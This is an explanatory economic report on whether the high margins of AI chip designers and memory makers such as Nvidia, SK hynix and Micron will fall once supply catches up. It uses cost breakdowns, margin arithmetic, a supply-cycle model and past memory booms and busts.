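# Will the high margins on AI chips and memory fall back, and how much cheaper would compute become?

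## How AI hardware is priced and what a scarcity premium is

AI hardware is the equipment companies use to train and run AI models. Its main part is the AI chip, a processor built for AI work, such as an Nvidia GPU, a Google TPU or an Amazon Trainium. The cost of compute includes the chips, memory, networking, cooling, buildings and electricity, and buyers usually measure it in dollars per hour for one chip.

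Since 2023, companies have wanted more AI chips and the memory that goes with them than the industry could make, and prices reflect the shortage. Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, now keeps about three quarters of its revenue after paying the direct cost of what it sells, up from a little under two thirds before the boom. If the shortage explains the increase, margins should shrink and compute should get cheaper once supply catches up. Otherwise, waiting for more factories may save buyers little.

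### From memory maker to AI developer

*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) traces an AI chip through the companies that handle it before anyone rents it. Firms such as Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom design the chip. A foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs, manufactures it; for the most advanced chips, the foundry is usually TSMC of Taiwan. Memory makers supply high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacks of DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, placed right beside the processor to feed it data quickly. Only SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM in quantity. Server makers such as Dell and Supermicro build the finished modules into servers and racks. Cloud companies buy the racks, install them in data centres and rent out computing time. AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of that time to train models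 and sell access to them. Some firms do several of these jobs. Google, for example, designs chips, runs a cloud and trains its own models.

Every seller in this supply chain charges more than its own costs, and its price becomes part of the next company's costs. Carpinelli and colleagues describe the main hardware segments as oligopolies, with few firms, high profit margins and steep barriers to entry, since a leading-edge chip factory costs tens of billions of dollars and takes rare expertise to run. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured the concentration of these markets with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which sums the squares of each firm's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 10,000, and US antitrust agencies regard anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated. HBM scores 4,174, while cloud infrastructure scores only 1,410. Advanced packaging, the step that joins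 processor and memory into one working unit, scores 8,100 because TSMC does about 90% of it.

When a supplier and the firm it sells to both have market power, their mark-ups compound, and the final price is higher than a single integrated firm would set. Economists call this double marginalization. For example, *AI Value Capture* (Nishball, Patel and Cheang, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated that Nvidia sold the DRAM on the boards of its GB300 system at a gross margin of about 75%. At that margin, customers paid four dollars for every dollar Nvidia paid a memory maker, and that dollar already included the memory maker's profit.

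### What one chip costs to make

Nvidia does not publish the production cost of its chips, so outsiders have to estimate it. The research organisation Epoch AI did this for the B200, a chip from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, in *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*. In its breakdown below, the last item is the total minus the named parts.

| Part of the B200 | Estimated cost | Share of total |
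| --- | --- | --- |
| High-bandwidth memory | $2,900 | 45% |
| Advanced packaging | $1,100 | 17% |
| Yield losses in packaging | $1,000 | 16% |
| Logic dies | $900 | 14% |
| Other parts | $500 | 8% |
| Total | $6,400 | 100% |

The B200's logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating, cost less than a third as much as its memory. Epoch AI put the price of a processed 12-inch wafer at $17,000. Each B200 needs two dies of about 800 square millimetres, and a wafer has room for roughly 64 of that size. If 60% of them work, a good die costs about $440, and two cost just under $900. The B200's 192 gigabytes of memory, at $15 per gigabyte, cost about $2,900.

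When a packaged unit fails its tests, the manufacturer cannot recover the dies or the memory inside. Each attempt uses about $3,800 of silicon and memory. If 79 of every 100 attempts succeed, the parts cost about $4,800 per good unit, and the extra $1,000 is the yield loss.

Epoch AI could not observe most of these inputs exactly, so it gave each a plausible range: $14 to $17 per gigabyte of HBM, a die yield of 40% to 70%, and a packaging yield of 65% to 95%. It then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value from each range and adds up the cost. This produces a range of possible costs with a central value. The range for yield losses is wide, from $420 to $1,700. The packaging estimate is the least direct. Epoch AI started from TSMC's packaging revenue, guessed Nvidia's share, and divided by the 4.5 to 5 million Blackwell units it expected Nvidia to ship.

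Epoch AI's $6,400 figure covers only the chip module, not Nvidia's research spending, its software, or the networking and data-centre equipment around the chip. At the reported selling prices of $30,000 to $40,000, the module would have a gross margin of around 80%, but Nvidia's company-wide margin was closer to 73% when Epoch AI made the comparison. Nvidia sells most of the chips inside servers and racks, along with other components that probably have lower margins.

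The estimate is also already dated, because it uses HBM prices from around late 2025. 박 (2026), in *HBM4 헐값이라더니”…美 IB가 본 SK하이닉스 가격은 달랐다*, reports that the investment bank Cantor heard at a trade show in August 2026 that SK hynix had set the price of HBM4, the next generation, at about $32 per gigabyte for Nvidia. At that price, 192 gigabytes would cost about $6,100, nearly as much as the entire B200 in Epoch AI's table. HBM4 is a better and more expensive product than the HBM3E in the B200, so the comparison overstates the price rise for the same product. Still, Han (2026), in *HBM prices set to double in 2027*, cites industry sources who think HBM prices could more than double again in 2027. The table is still a good guide to how the costs of a chip add up, but a poor one to what a new chip costs Nvidia in December 2026.

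### From cost to price

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of making the product. For a chip with price *P* and direct cost *C*, the gross margin *m* is (*P* − *C*) / *P*. Solving for the price gives

*P* = *C* / (1 − *m*)

At a margin of 50%, the price is twice the production cost. At 75% it is four times the cost, and at 80% it is five times, so a B200 that costs $6,400 to make would sell for $32,000. Each additional point of margin raises the price by more when the margin is already high. Going from 50% to 60% adds half the production cost to the price, while going from 70% to 80% adds one and two-thirds times the production cost. A change of a few points therefore affects the price far more at Nvidia's margins than at a supermarket's.

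When memory is sold twice, the two sellers' price-to-cost ratios multiply. If a memory maker earns a 60% margin, it charges 2.5 times its cost. If Nvidia then earns a 75% margin on that memory, it charges 4 times what it paid, so the customer pays ten times what the memory cost to make.

The formula also helps estimate pass-through, which is how much of a change in a component's price reaches the buyer of the finished product. As Akimitsu notes, a 1% rise in the price of an input raises the product's unit cost by 1% times the input's share of that cost. HBM's share of the B200's unit cost appears to be 45%, or about 57% counting the memory wasted in failed packages. If HBM doubled in price and nothing else changed, the chip would cost about $10,100 to make.

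The price customers would then pay depends on whether Nvidia maintains its percentage margin or its profit in dollars. To keep its gross margin at 80%, it would have to raise the price from $32,000 to about $50,000. To keep the same dollar profit, it would raise the price to only $35,700, and its gross margin would drop to 72%. The margin would then fall even though the chip became more expensive, so a forecast of lower margins is not necessarily a forecast of cheaper compute. TrendForce (2026), a market-research firm, expects more expensive memory to give suppliers such as Nvidia more justification for raising prices, though that leaves open by how much.

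Operating margin also subtracts spending on research, sales and administration. In the quarter to July 2026, NVIDIA had revenue of $96.2 billion and a gross margin of 75.0%. It spent about $8.4 billion on research and overheads, which left operating income of $63.7 billion, an operating margin of 66%. In the quarter to January 2021, NVIDIA (2021) reported a gross margin of 63.1%, but research and overheads took a third of its much smaller revenue, so the operating margin was only about 30%. Gross margin rose by 12 points between those quarters while operating margin more than doubled, because sales grew much faster than overheads. Gross margin is the more useful measure for the price of compute because it links production cost directly to price, whereas operating margin can collapse merely because a company sells less.

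### Why a margin can be high

A scarcity premium is the part of a price that exists only because demand temporarily exceeds what makers can supply. Factories take years to build, so output is nearly fixed in the short run. At the old prices, buyers would want more chips than are available, so sellers can raise prices until enough buyers drop out. Once new capacity opens, buyers no longer need to outbid each other and the premium disappears.

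HBM went through such a change in 2025. According to TrendForce's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026* (2025), buyers had more bargaining power when Nvidia opened talks in May about 2026 supplies, and early prices were low. By December, larger chip orders and a general memory shortage were pushing prices up. The same three companies sold the same product throughout, so the natural explanation is scarcity rather than a change in competition or quality.

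Unlike a scarcity premium, market power can persist when supply is plentiful. A seller has it when customers cannot easily go elsewhere, either because no rival exists or because switching is expensive. Nishball and colleagues see some market power in Nvidia's position, because other chips do not yet fully match its mature software and reliable deployments. A large market share alone does not prove market power, since, as Akimitsu concedes, a firm may hold one simply by being more efficient. Price differences between customers are stronger evidence. Cantor's contacts put SK hynix's HBM4 at $32 per gigabyte for Nvidia, $36 for Broadcom and $40 for AMD. If many sellers supplied interchangeable memory, competition would probably bring those prices together, so the spread, if the trade-show talk is accurate, suggests that bargaining position has some effect on price.

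A better product also earns a higher margin, with or without a shortage. By SemiAnalysis's measurements, the best GB300 configuration produces about 17 times as much model output per chip as the best configuration of the older H100, while its total cost of ownership is only about 70% higher. Nvidia could charge much more for such a chip and still leave the customer better off. That advantage lasts until a rival catches up, even if new memory factories ease the shortage.

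Of these causes, only scarcity has to disappear when supply catches up, but in practice it is hard to separate from the others. IDC (2026), another market-research firm, attributes the memory shortage mainly to AI demand but partly to "deliberate supply discipline", with producers favouring profitability over volume. To the extent that memory makers choose the shortage, it is a form of market power, and they could prolong it. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, use "bottleneck rents" to mean the profits of whoever controls a narrow point in the supply chain. The term is useful, but it covers both temporary and lasting bottlenecks.

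Sellers may also choose to charge less than a shortage allows. Nishball and colleagues argue that TSMC and Nvidia have done this because of concerns about antitrust regulators and long-term customers. Part of the scarcity premium then goes to someone else, such as a cloud company that buys chips at Nvidia's restrained price and rents them out at the market rate. If Nishball and colleagues are right, the end of the shortage could hurt the cloud company first, and Nvidia would have less of a premium to lose than its margin suggests.

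### Which margin counts as normal

Reversion means that a margin falls back towards its long-run level from before the boom. To predict reversion, you have to say what that level was, which isn't obvious.

A baseline is easier to set for Nvidia. Its gross margin was 64.9% in the quarter to January 2020, 63.1% a year later and 65.4% in the quarter to January 2022. It then dropped to 53.6% in the quarter to October 2022 and recovered to 63.3% in the next (NVIDIA, 2023). The dip came from unsold stock. NVIDIA's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2023 Results* records $2.17 billion of inventory charges in that financial year, enough to explain the whole fall in the company's adjusted annual margin from 66.8% to 59.2%. A margin in the mid-60s is therefore a fairer baseline than the October 2022 low. The choice matters a lot, because the 74.0% margin reached by October 2023 was 20 points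 above that low but less than 9 points above the January 2022 level.

Even that figure comes from a time when Nvidia depended far more on graphics cards for gaming. According to its finance chief's commentary, the average margin rises when data centres make up a larger share of sales. In the quarter to October 2026, they brought in $107.6 billion of Nvidia's $115.8 billion in revenue. Some of the rise in margin since 2022 must therefore come from selling proportionally more of a product that was always more profitable, and the end of the shortage would not reverse that part.

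Memory makers had no comparable plateau. DRAM from one company is largely interchangeable with DRAM from another, and new plants take years to come online, so the industry has swung between shortages with large profits and gluts with large losses. A memory maker's average margin therefore depends on which years are counted. A hypothetical maker with operating margins of 50%, 40%, 10%, −40% and 20% in five successive years averages 16% over the whole period, 45% over the first two years and about −3% over the last three.

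For memory, the most defensible baseline is probably the average margin over a whole cycle, including losses, because companies would stop building plants if they didn't expect to recover the cost over the cycle. But margins tend not to settle at that average. After a shortage, they have often fallen past it to below zero, so how much a buyer saves depends heavily on the year of purchase.

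## How far margins rose between 2023 and late 2026

Nvidia's margin jumped in 2023 and is only slightly higher today. SK hynix made an operating loss that year but now keeps a larger share of its revenue as profit than Nvidia does. Much of the rise in its margin came in the twelve months to September 2026.

| Company | Measure | Starting point | Autumn 2025 | Autumn 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
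| Nvidia | Gross margin | 63.1% (quarter to January 2021) | 73.4% | 74.8% |
| Nvidia | Operating margin | about 30% (same quarter) | 63% | 67% |
| SK hynix | Operating margin | below zero (2023) | 47% | 80% |

Nvidia's autumn figures are for quarters ending in October and come from its November 2026 results. SK hynix's are for quarters ending in September. For the latest quarter, SK hynix (2026) reported revenue of 104.6 trillion won and an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won. Nam (2026), in *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*, reports that revenue grew 328% over the year and operating profit grew 632%. A year earlier, revenue was therefore about 24.4 trillion won and operating profit about 11.4 trillion won, an operating margin of 47%.

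Only rows that use the same measure should be compared. SK hynix's operating margin was 76.3% in an earlier quarter, roughly ten points above Nvidia's at the time, which was about 66%. The Primer Desk (2026), an online analysis of Nvidia's business, makes the two companies look nearly equal because it compares SK hynix's operating margin with Nvidia's gross margin of 74.9%.

### Nvidia since 2023

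Nvidia's gross margin rose from 63.3% in the quarter ending January 2023 to 74.0% in the quarter ending October 2023, which means its prices went from 2.7 times its direct costs to 3.8 times. Three years later the margin was 74.8%, with prices just under 4 times direct costs.

Margins dipped in between. Nvidia's adjusted gross margin fell from 75.5% in the year ending January 2025 to 71.3% the year after. Most of the drop came in the first few months, since the margin was 72.7% in the July 2025 quarter and 73.6% in the October quarter. Adjusted margins from 2026 onwards are not quite comparable with these, because Nvidia now counts share-based pay as a cost in its adjusted figures (Blackwood, 2026, *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*). The table uses margins under standard US accounting rules, which included that cost all along.

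The October 2026 margin comes from a press release. Nvidia normally publishes its full quarterly filing the same day, but Oreskovic (2026) reported in *Nvidia says Q4 sales—the first Jensen-free quarter—will beat Wall Street targets* that this one would follow some weeks later.

Nvidia's profit growth over the year to October 2026 came almost entirely from higher sales. Revenue doubled from $57.0 billion to $115.8 billion, while gross margin rose by only 1.4 points. If the margin had stayed at 73.4%, gross profit would still have grown by about $43 billion. The wider margin added less than $2 billion.

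Some of those higher sales reflect higher prices. In August 2026, finance chief Colette Kress told investors that Nvidia could earn revenue of about $18 billion per gigawatt of data-centre capacity with Hopper chips, $25 billion with Blackwell, and $40 billion with the new Vera Rubin, according to FactSet's *NVIDIA Corp. (NVDA) Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). These figures are for different products. A Vera Rubin installation contains more of Nvidia's own processors and networking equipment, and it produces much more output per watt. If revenue per gigawatt more than doubled and the margin ended up close to where it began, Nvidia's direct costs per gigawatt must have more than doubled too.

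So if the shortage of AI chips got worse after 2023, Nvidia's margin barely shows it. One possible reason is that Nvidia charged less than buyers were willing to pay, as Nishball and colleagues argue. Another is that its suppliers raised their prices.

### The memory makers

SK hynix's total expenses (revenue minus operating profit) rose 63%, from about 13.1 trillion won in the third quarter of 2025 to about 21.3 trillion a year later, while its revenue more than quadrupled. About 90% of the extra 80 trillion won in revenue became operating profit.

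Margins become hard to compare as they approach 100%, so revenue per unit of spending is a more useful measure. In autumn 2025, SK hynix took in 1.9 won for every won it spent, counting research and overheads. A year later it took in 4.9. Nvidia's revenue per dollar spent rose from 2.7 dollars to 3.0. Even the small rise in SK hynix's margin during 2026, from 76.3% to 80%, raised its revenue per won spent from 4.2 to 4.9.

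SK hynix's quarterly operating profit was $62.8 billion, about four fifths of Nvidia's $77.5 billion. A year earlier, it was about a quarter of Nvidia's, converted at the same exchange rate.

The comparison between Micron and Nvidia has to use gross margins. The Primer Desk puts Micron's at 84.6% in the quarter to May 2026, against 74.9% for Nvidia in the quarter to April. The Primer Desk is a secondary source, but its figure for Micron is plausible because SK hynix, which sells similar products, had an operating margin above 76%, and its gross margin would be higher still. At 84.6%, Micron would be selling its products for 6.5 times what they cost to make.

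Nvidia then adds its own mark-up to any memory it buys and resells. If HBM earned the same margin as the rest of Micron's products, and Nvidia resold it at a 75% margin, the final customer would pay about 26 times the production cost. That is probably too high, because TrendForce's work from late 2025 suggests that ordinary server memory had become more profitable than HBM. By comparison, the customer would pay 10 times the production cost if the memory maker earned a 60% margin.

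Samsung, the largest DRAM maker, made a record operating profit of 107.4 trillion won (roughly $80 billion) in the third quarter of 2026, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. That is slightly more than Nvidia earned. However, the figure covers the whole company, including a phone business that lost money, so it doesn't show Samsung's margin on memory.

### Price and volume

A memory maker's revenue can grow because it sells more memory or because it charges more for it. Almost all of the recent growth came from price. TechRadar cites estimates by Counterpoint Research, a market-research firm, that DRAM revenue worldwide rose 369% over the year to just under $200 billion in the third quarter of 2026, while shipments rose only about 4%. Revenue was therefore 4.69 times its level a year earlier and volume 1.04 times. Dividing one by the other gives the change in revenue per unit:

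4.69 / 1.04 ≈ 4.5

Revenue rose by about $157 billion, whereas 4% more memory at the previous year's prices would have added less than $2 billion.

The 4% growth in shipments may not cover the same twelve months as the 369% growth in revenue, since TechRadar's article also describes the 4% as growth "in the quarter". But even if shipments had grown by 20% over the year, revenue per unit would still have risen 3.9-fold. The contract price of a standard 16-gigabit DDR5 chip, the kind used in ordinary servers and PCs, rose 5.5-fold, from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026.

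An average gigabyte of DRAM now costs about $15 ($1.90 per gigabit), according to Counterpoint. Epoch AI assumed the same price for the specialised memory (HBM) in a B200 AI chip in late 2025. HBM has become more expensive too. Counterpoint sees HBM4 heading towards $32 per gigabyte ($4 per gigabit), which matches the price that Cantor's contacts reported for Nvidia.

HBM revenue nearly doubled, but its share of all DRAM revenue fell because sales of conventional memory grew even faster. This suggests that HBM was not the only source of the memory makers' profits. Counterpoint attributes the growth in conventional memory to AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps and also need a lot of work from general-purpose servers that use standard DRAM. AI companies now compete with phone and PC makers for the output of the same factories. Phone and PC shipments fell by about 20% while total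 memory shipments grew slightly, as would be expected if memory prices included a scarcity premium.

It also means that a large part of the memory makers' profit comes from ordinary DRAM, which has a history of shortages and gluts. HBM prices respond more slowly because makers and chip designers negotiate them well ahead of delivery, so some of the increase in conventional memory prices may not have reached AI chips yet. This would fit industry forecasts that HBM prices could more than double in 2027.

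Memory prices were still rising at the end of 2026, though more slowly. DRAM revenue roughly doubled between the first and third quarters, growing about 44% a quarter on average. TrendForce expected contract prices of conventional DRAM to rise 10% to 15% in the fourth quarter. The benchmark price for NAND, the flash memory used for storage, stopped rising in October after 21 months of increases.

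### Memory's share of a chip's cost

Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% of what Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon spent on AI chip components in the first quarter of 2024 to 63% in the fourth quarter of 2025. It estimated the cost of memory, logic dies, advanced packaging and other components in every AI chip the four companies designed, multiplied each cost by the number of chips produced per quarter, and added up the results.

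Epoch AI gives two uncertainty ranges for each share. To get the narrower range, it sets the cost of memory to the 5th or 95th percentile of its estimate and keeps other costs at their central values. This gives 48% to 56% for early 2024 and 60% to 67% for late 2025, with no overlap. To get the wider range, it assumes memory is at one extreme and every other component is at the opposite extreme. This gives 42% to 62% for early 2024 and 54% to 73% for late 2025. These ranges overlap, so the share might not have risen under the most unfavourable assumptions.

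That outcome seems unlikely because it would take several large errors in opposite directions, which would also have to reverse between the two dates. If Epoch AI overestimates memory costs at both dates, both shares are too high, but there is still a rise between them.

A rising share doesn't prove that memory makers were earning a scarcity premium, because the share also rises if designers put more memory on each chip. Epoch AI's percentages do not separate higher prices from larger quantities. Total spending on components grew from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and memory accounted for roughly $20 billion of the $30 billion increase. About two thirds of the additional money therefore went to three memory makers, whatever the mix of price and quantity.

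Logic dies and packaging, which are mostly TSMC's business, fell from a combined 33% of component spending to 28%. TSMC's sales to AI-chip designers must still have grown a lot, since total component spending more than doubled. But TSMC did not increase its share of that spending during a severe shortage, despite its near-monopoly in advanced packaging. This fits the claim by Nishball and colleagues that TSMC charged less than it could have, although its margin can't be inferred from its share of spending.

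Epoch AI's series stops at the end of 2025, before most of the rise in memory prices. If the price of HBM doubled from its level at that time and other costs stayed the same, memory would make up about 77% of component spending.

### How the increase reached Nvidia's customers

Kress said in November 2025 that Nvidia's input costs were rising but that the company was working to keep its gross margin in the mid-seventies (Motley Fool, *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2025). It succeeded for most of the following year, and its margin was still 75.0% in the quarter to July 2026.

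On the August 2026 call, Kress lowered the forecast. She said memory prices had risen more than Nvidia expected and were "headed even higher into next year". Nvidia expected a gross margin of about 74% in the October quarter and a low of 71% to 72% in the January quarter. It expected the margin to then settle at 72% to 73% in the financial year 2028, which begins in February 2027, as price increases took effect.

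The margin for the October quarter was higher than that, at 74.8%, but in November Nvidia again forecast 71% to 72%, this time for the January quarter, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026). Memory is the only reason Kress gave for the lower forecast, but other things may also play a part. Blackwood notes that Nvidia's rack-sized systems combine processors, memory and networking with different cost structures, so a change in what Nvidia sells can shift the average margin.

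Nvidia is passing on at least some of the increase. Bloomberg News reported in August 2026 that Nvidia is raising the price of servers containing its AI chips by more than 15%, according to a Bloomberg column republished by Advisor Perspectives. Given the date, these are probably the increases Kress mentioned. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) also links a revised pricing strategy for the financial year 2028 to rising costs.

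The price increase and the margin forecast allow a rough estimate of Nvidia's cost and gross profit per server. For example, a server that sold for $100,000 at a gross margin of 75% would have cost Nvidia $25,000 and brought in $75,000 of gross profit. A margin of 71.5% in the January quarter, before the new prices apply, implies that the cost has risen to $28,500. At a price of $115,000 and a margin of 72.5%, the middle of Nvidia's forecast for the following year, the cost would be about $31,600 and the gross profit about $83,400.

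On these figures, Nvidia's cost per server rises by $6,600 and its price by $15,000. Its percentage margin falls, but its dollar profit on each server rises by 11%. Nvidia would have to charge about $126,500 to keep its margin at 75%, or about $106,600 to keep its dollar profit unchanged. The reported price is between the two.

The estimate is rough, because the 15% applies to servers while the margin forecast covers the whole company, and Nvidia is switching from Blackwell to Vera Rubin at the same time. But the direction is fairly clear. Nvidia's margin forecast for early 2027 fell because the memory shortage is worsening, not because margins are returning to earlier, lower levels, and customers will pay more. Cheaper memory would not automatically reverse the price increase. If the cost of the server in this example fell back to $25,000 and Nvidia left the price at $115,000, the customer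 would save nothing and Nvidia's gross margin would rise to 78%.

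## The case that margins will return to their old levels

The usual argument for reversion is that sellers spend their high profits on new factories, which eventually turn the shortage into a surplus. A chip factory takes years to build, and rivals who start building during the same shortage tend to finish at about the same time. Sellers then cut prices to cost, or below it, to keep their plants busy.

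The venture capital firm Madrona holds a broader version of this view. In its essay *From Scarcity To Abundance*, it argues that every earlier technology boom centred on a scarce resource and that the scarcity always ended. Its best example is the telecoms boom of the 1990s, when companies raised hundreds of billions of dollars to control bandwidth. When Global Crossing and WorldCom went bankrupt, buyers picked up their fibre for a small fraction of its cost, and services such as YouTube and Netflix, which could not have paid 1999 prices for bandwidth, became viable. Madrona expects margins on chips, memory and power to shrink in the same way, and suggests that present conditions may end within five years.

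Madrona invests in start-ups, many of which would benefit from cheap compute, so it has an interest in margins falling. It also chose its examples knowing how they turned out. One of those examples weakens its argument. Cloud computing stopped being scarce in the 2010s, but Madrona concedes that Amazon's cloud business is still extremely profitable. So margins don't necessarily fall when a shortage ends. That depends on how much capacity arrives and how demand has changed in the meantime.

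### Why late supply can overshoot

Suppose buyers will take *Q* chips per period at a price of *P* = 140 − *Q*. In the long run a chip costs 40 to make, including a normal return on the factory, and the industry can make 100 chips per period. The price is then 140 − 100 = 40, so makers earn only the normal return.

Demand now jumps to *P* = 240 − *Q*. New factories take one period to build, so the industry still makes 100 chips and the price rises to 140. The table shows what happens next, depending on how much capacity the makers add. The margin, (*P* − 40) / *P*, is lower than a gross margin would be because the cost of 40 includes the return on the factory.

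| Demand | Capacity | Price | Margin over long-run cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *P* = 140 − *Q* | 100 | 40 | 0% |
| *P* = 240 − *Q* | 100 | 140 | 71% |
| *P* = 240 − *Q* | 200 | 40 | 0% |
| *P* = 240 − *Q* | 220 | 20 | −100% |

At a capacity of 200, the price returns to its starting level. At 220, only 10% too much, the price falls to half the cost of production. Makers can easily overbuild by that much, because each decides how much to build without knowing its rivals' plans, and all decide while the price is 140. Economists call the resulting swings a hog cycle, after a similar pattern in pig farming.

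A chipmaker can lose less money by selling chips below cost than by closing its factory. Suppose a chip costs $40, of which $15 goes on materials, power and wages and $25 covers the factory, which is already built. If the chip sells for $20, closing the factory would save $15 per chip but give up $20 of revenue, leaving the owner $5 worse off.

Micron was in roughly this position in the winter of 2022–23. Micron (2023) reported a net loss of $2.5 billion for the six months to March, but its operations still brought in $1.3 billion of cash. The main reason for the difference was $3.9 billion of depreciation, which is that period's share of the cost of plants and equipment bought earlier.

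The example so far assumes that demand jumps once and then stops rising. Suppose instead that demand rises by 100 every period, from *P* = 240 − *Q* to 340 − *Q* to 440 − *Q*, and that makers always build enough capacity to meet the previous period's demand at a price of 40. Capacity then goes from 100 to 200 to 300. The price is 240 − 100 = 140 in the first period, 340 − 200 = 140 in the second and 440 − 300 = 140 in the third, so the margin stays at 71% even though supply triples.

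In this version of the model, the price equals 40 plus the growth in demand while factories are being built. If factories took two periods to build instead of one, the price would settle at 240. For margins to fall, supply therefore has to catch up with demand, and a long list of new factories is not enough to show that it will. Margins can drop without demand falling. If demand growth slowed from 100 per period to 50, the price would drop to 90 and the margin to 56%. If demand stopped growing, the price would return to 40 one period later, or go lower if makers had started factories for growth that didn't come.

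The model probably overstates how far prices fall. Around a price of 40, its buyers take only about 2% more chips when the price drops by 10%. Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov (2026), in *Photons = Tokens*, argue that demand for AI computing responds much more strongly to price. They cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released a strong AI model in January 2025 that cost about a tenth as much to run as competing models, and they say that use grew so much that total energy consumption did not fall. If buyers instead spent the same total of 14,000 whatever the price, a capacity of 220 would lower the price from 140 to 64, rather than to 20, and the price would not fall to cost until capacity reached 350.

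### What happened after earlier peaks

DRAM margins collapsed after each of the two booms before the current one. Nvidia's margin also dropped after the cryptocurrency booms of 2018 and 2021–22, when miners stopped buying its graphics cards.

| Company | Measure | High | Low | Months between |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SK hynix | Operating margin | 57% (third quarter of 2018) | 3% (fourth quarter of 2019) | 15 |
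| Micron | Gross margin | 61.0% (quarter to August 2018) | 26.6% (quarter to November 2019) | 15 |
| SK hynix | Operating margin | 35% (third quarter of 2021) | −67% (first quarter of 2023) | 18 |
| Micron | Gross margin | 47.2% (quarter to March 2022) | −32.7% (quarter to March 2023) | 12 |
| Nvidia | Gross margin | 64.5% (quarter to April 2018) | 54.7% (quarter to January 2019) | 9 |
| Nvidia | Gross margin | 65.5% (quarter to May 2022) | 43.5% (quarter to July 2022) | 3 |

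In the autumn of 2018, SK hynix (2018) announced a record operating profit of 6.47 trillion won on revenue of 11.42 trillion. Its DRAM prices had risen 1% over the quarter, but its flash memory prices had already fallen 10%. The company had just completed a new factory, M15, and was expanding another in Wuxi, China. It expected both to add to its output in the first half of 2019, so the new capacity arrived after the peak, much as in the model.

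The contract price of DRAM then fell from above $8 in September 2018 to $2.80 the next year, according to Asia Economy's *SK Hynix Operating Profit Hits 7-Year Low, Rebound Expected This Year (Comprehensive)*. Most of that drop came out of SK hynix's margin. At an operating margin of 57%, a company's revenue is 2.3 times its total costs, and at 3% the two are almost equal. With unchanged costs per chip, prices would have had to fall by about 55% to shrink the margin that much. They fell by about 65%, so the cost of making a chip probably fell as well. (This is only approximate, because SK hynix also sells flash memory.)

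SK hynix (2020) attributed the slump to economic uncertainty, growing stocks of unsold chips and cautious purchasing by its customers, rather than to its new factories. By that account, demand mattered at least as much as supply.

Micron's *Form 8-K* (2018) shows a similar peak for the American company, with a gross margin of 61.0%. Fifteen months later, the margin was about 27%, or $1.37 billion on revenue of $5.14 billion. Revenue was lower than a year earlier but direct costs were 15% higher, so Micron was probably shipping more memory for less money.

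The second cycle started from a lower peak and fell much further. SK hynix made an operating profit of 4.17 trillion won on record sales in the third quarter of 2021, according to ETNews' *3rd quarter sales of 11.805 trillion won 'highest in history'*. By the first quarter of 2023, it was losing 67 won for every 100 won of sales (SK hynix, 2023). Micron's gross margin fell to −32.7%, partly because of a $1.43 billion charge for inventory that had lost value. Without that charge, the margin would have been about 6%, still 41 percentage points lower than a year earlier.

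Memory makers respond to such losses by cutting production. SK hynix, Micron and Kioxia began putting fewer wafers into production at the end of 2022, and Samsung joined them in April 2023, as KED Global's *SK Hynix expects second-half market recovery after record Q1 loss* reports. By the third quarter of 2024, SK hynix's operating margin was 40% and its profit had passed the 2018 record, according to TrendForce. That record had stood for six years, which supports the case for reversion. But buyers had perhaps a year and a half to get cheap memory between the bottom of the market and the return of high margins.

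Nvidia's two dips in margin are weaker evidence, because charges for surplus stock contributed to both. NVIDIA's *Form 10-Q* puts the margin at its 2018 peak at 64.5%, and nine months later it was 54.7%. NVIDIA's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2019 Results* attributes the lower margin to about $128 million of charges for surplus DRAM, circuit boards and other parts. Without those charges, the margin would have been 60.5%, about the same as in the previous quarter. The drop in 2022 was larger and quicker. NVIDIA (2022) reported that revenue fell 19% in three months, while similar charges raised direct costs from $2.9 billion to $3.8 billion.

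Nvidia didn't have much of a scarcity premium to lose in either case. Its gross margin was fairly steady apart from two write-offs. It was 61.9% in the quarter to January 2018, just before the first peak, 64.8% in the summer of 2021, and 65.5% at the second peak. After the first dip, the margin was back at 64.9% within a year. After the second, it recovered to 63.3% by January 2023, a little below the earlier peak, and reached 70.1% by July 2023 as orders for AI chips took off.

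Nvidia has gained roughly ten points of margin since then, and no past episode shows what would happen to that gain in a glut. The evidence that margins fall back is much stronger for memory, where products are nearly interchangeable and prices have collapsed before.

### Orders that disappear

During a shortage, orders overstate what buyers need. A company that needs 100 chips and expects its supplier to deliver half of any order has a reason to ask for 200. Or it can order 100 from each of two suppliers, take whichever delivery comes first and cancel the other. Both practices are known as double ordering. Suppliers can't easily tell real orders from duplicates, so they may build for both. In the model, orders that overstated true demand by 10% could lead makers to build 220 instead of 200.

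Stockpiling has a similar effect even when buyers use everything they order. Suppose they use 100 chips a month and normally keep one month's supply in reserve. A shortage then makes them nervous enough to hold three months' supply. If they build up the extra 200 chips over six months, they order about 133 a month. Once they feel safe, they run the reserve back down over the next six months and order only about 67 a month, so sales halve even though they still use 100 chips a month.

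Nvidia has previously committed to buying parts for sales that did not happen. When it warned investors about the quarter to July 2022, NVIDIA (2022) said the charges came partly from long-term purchase commitments it had made "during a time of severe component shortages". Stock had also built up after the 2018 boom, when Nvidia's own inventory almost doubled in a year, from $796 million to $1.57 billion, rising from 65 to 143 days of sales. Distributors and retailers also held unsold graphics cards. On NVIDIA's *NVDA Q4 2019 Earnings Call*, Kress named those cards first among three reasons for the fall in gaming revenue.

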